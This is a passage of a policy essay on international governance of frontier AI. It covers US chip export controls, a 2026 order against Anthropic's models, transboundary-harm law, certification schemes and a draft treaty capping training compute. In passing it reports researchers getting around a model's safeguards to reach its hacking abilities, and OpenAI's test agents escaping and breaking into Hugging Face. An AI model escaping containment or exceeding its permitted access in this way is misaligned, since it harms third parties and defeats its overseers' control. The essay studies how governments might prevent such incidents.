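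Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that BIS controls any chip that scores 4,800 or more. The GB300 processor in the example scores 2,500 × 16, or 40,000, so 300 of them reach 12 million. Fewer would be enough if BIS counted the higher speeds the chip reaches with shorter number formats.

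That is a very low limit for training. A data centre that stayed just under it would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. A Chinese developer could try to assemble 10,000 chips from 34 small data centres, but a single training run would require the centres to work together over a network, and the rule adds up the computing power of centres that do. Answering customers' requests is easier to divide among separate sites. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may therefore train at home and run their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of its work, *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

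The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or licence rules. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

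Early reports suggest that the rule matters. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Similarly, a developer in the worked example that lost half its chips would wait twice as long, though training is only part of the work between releases. Moonshot's figure is also a forecast from people close to a company that would like the rule removed.

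Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship model in November. The new rule could push that into 2027, but the model was already late because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Some of the slowdown in Chinese AI therefore comes from these defences, and nobody has yet separated their effect from the rule's.

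### The defence bill and China's draft controls

The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip policy in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chip sales to China that BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. The chips include Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers.

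House and Senate leaders want stricter controls and have agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add them. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The United States already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, so the bill would mostly stop this or a later administration from reversing that policy. Neither chamber had voted on the final text by 4 December.

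A separate bill would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House has passed it, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026). In November, without waiting for the Senate, BIS regulated the supply of chips to the data centre instead of the rental itself.

China has also proposed export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licences for open-source exports.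 The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The draft would do little about danger from a model that stays in Hangzhou, because nobody exports it. It might affect Chinese companies that train models abroad, if they need permission to take their methods to a rented data centre. They could then need a US licence for the chips and a Chinese licence for the technology.

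### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The United States has also applied export controls to finished models. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, in any country, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

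Anthropic had recently released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

Concern about cyberattacks prompted the order. Another American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, giving them access to the models' full hacking abilities. The letter also mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn.

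Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS demand a licence if an item is too likely to end up with a foreign military intelligence service. Mayer Brown doubts that either reaches as far as the letter did:

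- BIS had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- It had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software on a remote server was not an export.
- The provision on military intelligence names specific countries, but the order covered foreigners from all of them, including allies.

These are strong objections, and the pending bill on remote access supports the second, because Congress would hardly need to grant BIS a power it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government withdrew it before any court had settled the question. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

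The government withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign staff and "Anthropic's foreign national employees", in the words of the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he ended the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to extra safeguards that the company had added. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

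The government never published the letter containing the order, but nothing in the accounts of it restricts training, so Anthropic could have started a larger training run the same day. The order did restrict internal use by foreign employees, because American export law treats showing a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. On paper, these employees needed a licence to work with Mythos 5 for two weeks, and with Fable 5 for four days longer, while their American colleagues did not. The explicit exemption for foreign employees on 26 June confirms that the original order had covered them.

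Restricting access by nationality is a crude way to make internal deployment safer. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so a similar letter about an unreleased model could seriously disrupt work on it, and the government could send one overnight. But an agent that escapes from its sandbox is just as dangerous if an American started the test. The order also treated foreign safety testers the same as foreign spies. Britain's AISI would have needed a licence to test Mythos 5 in mid-June.

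Critics also questioned the motive for the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary licensing system that acts after the fact, and suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic for a dispute over military use of its models. The reported security flaw is a simpler explanation, but the government kept the letter secret and skipped outside review, so it did little to rule out retaliation.

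The United States has no general export control on model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights are unpublished). The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed it. BIS could still send another developer a letter like the one to Anthropic.

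### Smuggling, old stocks, Chinese chips and cheaper training

Some restricted chips get past export controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 750,000 chips, or 75 times the 10,000 in the worked example. Many would be older and slower, and scattered among companies that use them for other purposes, but even a small fraction could support a frontier training run.

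SemiAnalysis's public evidence is trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of the mismatch could be innocent, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it goes first. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Many of the servers are also ordinary ones that need no licence. But shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. The statistics show that expensive AI hardware reaches China through other countries, but the figure of 1.5 gigawatts depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to its clients.

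Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The November rule covers overseas data centres, so a Chinese developer may, oddly, find it easier to rent American chips in the United States than in Thailand.

Chips that a developer already owns keep working after a new control takes effect. BIS can refuse to license replacements, but it can't take back chips already in China. The controls therefore constrain developers gradually, as their old chips wear out or fall behind new ones.

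China also makes its own chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which it began selling widely in 2025, does about 0.8 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, roughly a third of the GB300 processor's rate. At the same 40% efficiency, a training run that takes 16.5 weeks on 10,000 of Nvidia's chips would need about 31,000 of Huawei's to finish in the same time. That would take a lot of electricity and engineering work, but it is possible for a company with state support. The harder limit is the number of these chips that Chinese factories can produce without ASML's best machines, which is why the American rules also cover chip production.

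Chip controls are also less effective when developers can train models with less computing power. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, which would have saved it some of the computing power that Anthropic had used. Chip controls don't restrict either method, and a shortage of chips gives developers a stronger reason to look for more such methods.

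### Whose development the controls slow

Export controls can cause delay even if some chips are smuggled past them. Smuggled chips cost more, arrive irregularly and are hard to assemble into one large cluster without anyone noticing. The November rule made suppliers more cautious within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks had paused loans for related data centres. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It would be surprising if none of this slowed Chinese developers, and Moonshot's forecast and the worked example both make a delay of a few months plausible.

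Export controls delay the supplying country's rivals. Tang says the American controls aim to keep an edge over China in AI. BIS gives reasons that overlap with safety, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but whether a company needs a licence depends on where it has its headquarters. A Chinese developer needs one even if its containment is excellent, while a careless company in Austin does not. Even if the controls had worked perfectly since 2022, they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because an American company was running the agents.

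A government could use the same method for safety. The January rule already sets conditions on chip sales, including requiring the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users. BIS could also require the buyer to protect its model weights and keep test environments off the internet, and it could cancel future deliveries to a developer that refused. Records of who holds large numbers of chips could also help states check compliance with an agreement on AI development. Conditions on sales between American companies would need a different law, since no export takes place.

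The best argument for the current controls is that a longer lead lets American developers slow down without falling behind China. Amodei's six-week delay is easier to accept if Chinese developers are a year behind than if they are three months behind. But the controls don't restrict Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google, which can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell them.

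## Duties and agreements between states on AI development

Most countries export nothing that a frontier developer needs, so they have nothing to withhold, but they can still act against the developer's government. International law already requires a state to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other states, and governments could agree on stricter rules for AI. Unlike an import rule, the existing duty applies before any product crosses a border, but a threatened state would struggle to enforce it in time.

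### The duty to prevent harm abroad

The duty comes from a dispute over sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, which damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State from the 1920s. Canada and the United States went to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal ordered the smelter to stop causing damage in Washington and made Canada responsible for ensuring that it did, although a private company owned the smelter. The tribunal also set limits on the fumes and required the company to measure them.

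The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, later developed the idea. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, the Court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In Pulp Mills (2010), Argentina objected to two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court held that states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant environmental damage to their neighbours, and must assess the environmental impact of industrial projects that might cause it.

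The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by authorising the mills without first informing the two countries' joint river commission, but Argentina could not prove harmful pollution. One mill had already been running for more than two years, and the Court let it continue. Uruguay faced no sanction beyond the finding that it had acted unlawfully.

The duty applies even before any damage occurs. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the ICJ confirmed that the duty arises when there is "a risk of significant harm to the environment", as the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog notes.

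The fullest account of the duty of prevention is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law. Its articles cover harm to people, property and the environment. They are not a treaty. Pemmaraju's *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) reports that the UN General Assembly merely "took note" of them, and the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them. The basic duty of prevention still binds states as customary law, but the more detailed procedures in the articles are closer to proposals.

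### The 2001 articles applied to a training run

Suppose that the company in Austin plans another training run of 10^26 operations, and that the United States follows the articles to the letter. The federal government would have to do the following:

1. Require the company to get permission before the run starts, and again before any major change (Article 6).
2. Base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm in other countries (Article 7). The company could write the assessment, but the government would answer for its conclusions.
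3. If the assessment showed a risk of significant harm abroad, notify the states likely to suffer it, send them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their replies before deciding (Article 8).
4. Consult any of those states that asked, and weigh the danger to them against the value of the run and the cost of precautions (Articles 9 and 10).
5. Share relevant information during the run and prepare plans for an emergency (Articles 12 and 16).

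If the consultations failed, the United States could still authorise the run, as long as it took the other states' interests into account. A state that had received no notice could ask for one if it gave documented reasons. During the consultations that followed, it could ask the United States to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the run for a reasonable time.

No US federal or state law requires permission to train a frontier model, and California's confidential summaries of internal risks do not go to foreign governments.

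The articles would also be awkward to apply. A smelter has one or two neighbours, but an escaped agent can reach a server in almost any country, so the United States might have to notify nearly everyone. The Commission suggests sharing information through an international organisation when many states are involved, though no such organisation exists for AI. Timing is another problem. On 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips the run would take about 16 weeks, so the wait for replies could last longer than the training. (Six months is a maximum, and states could agree on three weeks.)

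The articles apply to a training run if it carries a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. A 2% chance of $200 billion in damage would easily qualify, while 17,000 unwanted edits on a German wiki might not. The relevant risk is the one a properly informed observer would see, even if the people running the activity underestimate it. After the incidents of 2026, a government could hardly claim that an agent's escape from a test was unforeseeable.

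### Physical harm, reasonable care and late claims

The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes "through [its] physical consequences". The Commission added this condition to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policy, but it also excludes some of the harm that AI might do. Fumes and fallout clearly meet the condition. A data centre is physical too, but the harm from an escaped agent travels as information. If the agent switched off ventilators in a Munich hospital, the result would be physical, but not if it only copied the patients' records. Even with the ventilators, the United States could argue that the harm came from the agent's commands and not from the physical nature of the data centre.

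The Commission gives the example of a weapons stockpile, which carries an inherent risk that explosives will go off by accident. Storing weapons does not by itself lead to someone firing them. By analogy, a thief's misuse of stolen weights would probably fall outside the articles. An agent that breaks out by itself is more like the accidental explosion, so I think the articles are more likely to cover it. No court has decided the point.

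Other legal arguments do not depend on this condition. Walton's *Duties Owed* applies the duty to prevent and redress cross-border harm to low-intensity, state-sponsored cyberattacks. The duty may also cover harm by OpenAI's agents, which had no state sponsor, because the Trail smelter had none either.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on human rights law instead. The European Court of Human Rights has held that even a natural disaster can trigger a state's duty to protect life. The paper infers that the duty applies whatever form the threat takes, so it would cover AI from the design phase to a system that nobody controls. The paper also cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has held that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if the cause lies within it. This argument suits the development stage better than the 2001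 articles do. But the duty to protect life does not cover damage to databases, and neither the United States nor China accepts the jurisdiction of either court.

Where the duty applies, a state must show due diligence, the care that one would expect of a good government. It does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. More dangerous activities require more care. When a private company carries out the activity, the state must set suitable rules and enforce them.

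The United States could point to California's law and its own voluntary framework as evidence of due diligence. A claimant could cite the Alabama arbitration of 1872 in response. Britain had failed to stop a private shipyard from building a warship for the Confederacy, and argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a state's duty to amend inadequate laws. By the same reasoning, the United States could not defend itself by saying that Congress had never given the executive branch the power to stop a training run. The claimant would still have to show what a good government does about frontier AI, and governments have not agreed on that.

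Enforcement usually comes after the damage. Fumes from the Trail smelter in Canada had been drifting into Washington State for more than a decade before the final arbitration award. A state that wanted to act earlier against an AI risk would need evidence about a model it might never have heard of. Article 14 of the International Law Commission's draft articles on preventing transboundary harm lets the state where the model is being developed withhold information that is vital to national security or protects industrial secrets. That state must still share as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk. The claimant would also need a court with jurisdiction, and while Canada agreed to the Trail arbitration, neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

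Victims could sue the developer themselves. Article 15 would give foreigners the same access to American courts as Americans have. But liability law is still mostly national, as Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*. When AI causes harm across borders, it is often unclear which country's courts should hear the case and whose law they should apply, and standards of compensation vary widely. Tran looks for remedies in the rules on nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, such as strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and shared compensation funds. A fund might pay a German hospital sooner than a lawsuit would, and it could encourage developers to take more care if riskier ones had to pay more into it. Tran does not propose a specific scheme, because competition between states makes a binding agreement on liability unlikely for now.

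### Certifying the home state

An agreement could add a common standard and a penalty for ignoring it, both of which the general duty lacks. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and check whether each state enforces them on its developers. It would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or models. The proposal borrows from existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well states supervise aviation but does not inspect every aircraft.

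Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. The organisation could make both measures a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified jurisdiction would risk losing its own certificate. International sanctions normally require countries to act together, and they often fail because each country would rather let the others bear the cost. Under this rule, members could avoid enforcing the standard only if they acted together.

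In this design, an import rule enforces a standard for development. Under the EU AI Act, Europe can threaten a company only with the loss of its own European sales, so it has no leverage over a company with none. Certification puts other companies' sales at risk. Suppose a home state sells $200 billion of goods and services a year to certified countries, and AI developed there plays a part in a quarter of those sales. If the state lost its certificate because it failed to supervise one laboratory, its exporters could lose up to $50 billion in sales a year, even if the laboratory's dangerous model had never left its servers. Carmakers and banks would then have a reason to want the laboratory supervised.

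The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a gearbox whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Members would have to rely on declarations and audits, which catch careless companies more easily than dishonest ones.

The size of the home state matters even more. If the United States lost its certificate, members would have to refuse goods made with American AI, including many from their own factories, so they would probably back down before the United States did. The threat of withdrawing a certificate is much more credible against a small country that attracts developers by promising not to regulate them. Once the main home states had accepted the rules, certification could therefore stop companies from moving to escape them.

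Members would also have to agree on the standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these jurisdictions regulate similar matters in very different ways. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea add a numerical threshold. A certifier could probably get agreement that developers should assess risks, but would find it harder to settle which developers should do so and when. If members agreed on testing before release, a certified state could still leave internal deployment unregulated.

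Trager and colleagues deliberately leave out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. They expect arms control to take longer and hope civilian rules will be a testing ground for it. In the meantime, a government could use a secret model for cyber operations and keep its certificate.

### A draft agreement to limit training

Other proposals would restrict development directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent version. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence (AI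 far more capable than people at every mental task). Their agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical AI |
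| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10^23 | Banned |

The run in Austin would use a hundred times as much computing as the main limit allows. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict which abilities a new model will have, and because better methods keep making small runs more productive. Because methods keep improving, the agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

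The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. Before a training run in the monitored range, the developer would have to submit all its training code and data and an estimate of the computing power needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it would use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour looked worrying.

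States would also have to find the chips and, within 120 days, move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities open to inspection. Seven of the newer GB300 processors would exceed this limit, while the American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres starts at about 300 GB300s. States would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

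The limit on chips is low so that someone with a permitted cluster could break the ban on large runs only very slowly. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits later.

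### What inspectors would have to observe

An agreement between rivals works only if each side can check the other.

| What inspectors need to know | Methods | How well they work |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, power use, public records | Reliable above 100,000 H100s; probably adequate down to about 10,000 |
| Where smaller clusters are | Sales records, interviews, police work, inspections at short notice | Unproven if the state helps to hide them |
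| What a declared training run involves | Review of code and data, inspectors on site, copies of the model | Plausible, but rival states have never tried it |
| What else the declared chips are doing | Physical access; later, tamper-resistant controls in the chips | In late 2025, secure chip controls were probably two to five years away |
| How a company uses its own models | Activity logs, staff interviews, access to unreleased models | METR has done some of this with companies' consent |
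| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Unproven |

Small clusters are a bigger problem than the table suggests. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, just small enough to escape foreign spies, could complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in about three days at 40% of full speed. Finding it would depend on local police and whistleblowers, who may not help much if their own government built it. States also do not know how many chips they are looking for, since the number smuggled into China, for example, is uncertain.

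After inspectors find the chips, they still have to tell training from ordinary use. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, just as it does for customers. Controls built into the chips might eventually report how the chips are being used. Scher and colleagues think that engineers could adapt existing chips to do this within one or two years, but in November 2025 they knew of no significant progress since a 2024 study of the idea. Until the controls exist, inspectors would need continuing access to the buildings that house the chips.

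The draft is weakest on internal use. It restricts training but largely leaves companies free to run the models they already have. Scher and colleagues focus on training because they think the world should stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run or can do much of the work of AI research. Once such a model exists, an agreement would also have to control use, which would require more intrusive inspections.

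That point may already have passed, since AI seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. A training limit also does nothing about existing agents. If the agreement had come into force on 1 July 2026, the prototype that attacked Hugging Face a week later would still have been on OpenAI's servers.

METR's work inside the companies is the best guide to inspecting internal use, and it shows that an outsider can learn a good deal. But the companies had agreed to the work and could keep evidence out of the published account. METR is also an American nonprofit, so its access doesn't show what a Chinese inspector would be allowed to see. An agreement could instead require developers to report how much computing power they use to run their own models internally. That figure would be easier to check than a transcript, but it would not show whether a thousand agents were fixing software or designing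 the next model.

Scher and colleagues see older treaties as encouraging precedents. International inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, and states declared 97 chemical weapons plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, most of which inspectors have verified as destroyed. These precedents are good evidence that rival governments will admit foreign inspectors, but weaker evidence that inspection would work for AI, because AI models, unlike chemical plants, can be copied onto a hard disk. The comparison is fairly good for AI chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories.

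### Secrecy, sovereignty and countries that stay outside

Developers and governments would object that inspectors could steal their methods. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would read the code and data under supervision and could not take storage devices away, and the host would log their access. These rules protect data better than ideas, because an inspector can remember a training method. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan. Trager and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving inspections to the home state's regulator, so that foreigners check only how the regulator works. But other countries would then have to trust a government that may want its developers to beat foreign competitors.

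Both designs involve the same trade-off, because foreign inspectors provide better assurance but also learn more secrets. A national regulator is probably enough for incident reports and general risk assessments. But I doubt that the United States or China would rely on the other's regulator to verify a ban on large training runs.

Sovereignty is a bigger problem for the draft agreement than for certification. A university in Lyon training a model with 5 × 10^22 operations would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, and either could refuse. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without these two countries, that others could join the governing council later, and that owners would keep their chips. Trager and colleagues offer other countries more, since even states without frontier developers would get seats on the board.

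Sovereignty is also a reason for an agreement. A country whose hospitals could be harmed if an AI test in California isn't contained has already lost some control over its own affairs. The Commission's 2001 articles start from the same idea, that a state's freedom to act within its territory "is not unlimited".

An agreement to halt AI development would also have to deal with states that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. They propose denying chips to states outside the agreement, then imposing sanctions, and finally disrupting any project that continues. They do not specify how, but disrupting another country's data centre could mean sabotage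 or an attack, which would be extremely dangerous if that country had nuclear weapons.

The nuclear precedent is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues accept that a ban on superintelligence could not tolerate even one such failure. More modest agreements can still help when some countries stay out. For example, if only ten countries promised to warn one another about escaped agents, the warnings would be useful.

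### Where diplomacy stands

In autumn 2026 governments talked about AI a good deal but agreed to very little on development.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could carry a warning about an agent that had escaped during a test, but there is no sign that either country is obliged to send one. By contrast, within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had adopted a treaty that obliges states to notify other states of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

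Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain under human control, as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Such an agreement would govern how armed forces use AI, not how it is trained or tested.

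The Paris Call of 9 November is the only one of the autumn's initiatives that expressly covers development before release. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models, "including during training and internal use". Developers only recognise that a company's internal governance must require real-time monitoring of models' emerging abilities and reporting lines that protect internal researchers. The signatories commit to following safety standards throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities.

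Most of these promises leave the signatories a lot of discretion. The shutdown mechanisms apply only to operations within the developer's control, which excludes a copy that has escaped to somebody else's server. OpenAI could already have stopped its hacking test in July, but had difficulty recognising that it should. Outside evaluation is due only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, the signatories merely recognise the value of sharing information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration has no deadlines or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

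The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories to the declaration, including Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The Canadian list in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) has six governments and ten companies, probably because the declaration was still open for signature. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made promises about training and internal use in a declaration that the US government has not signed.

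On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The governments that negotiate the framework would decide whether it covers training and internal deployment. Even if they met the deadline, it would arrive in late 2027.
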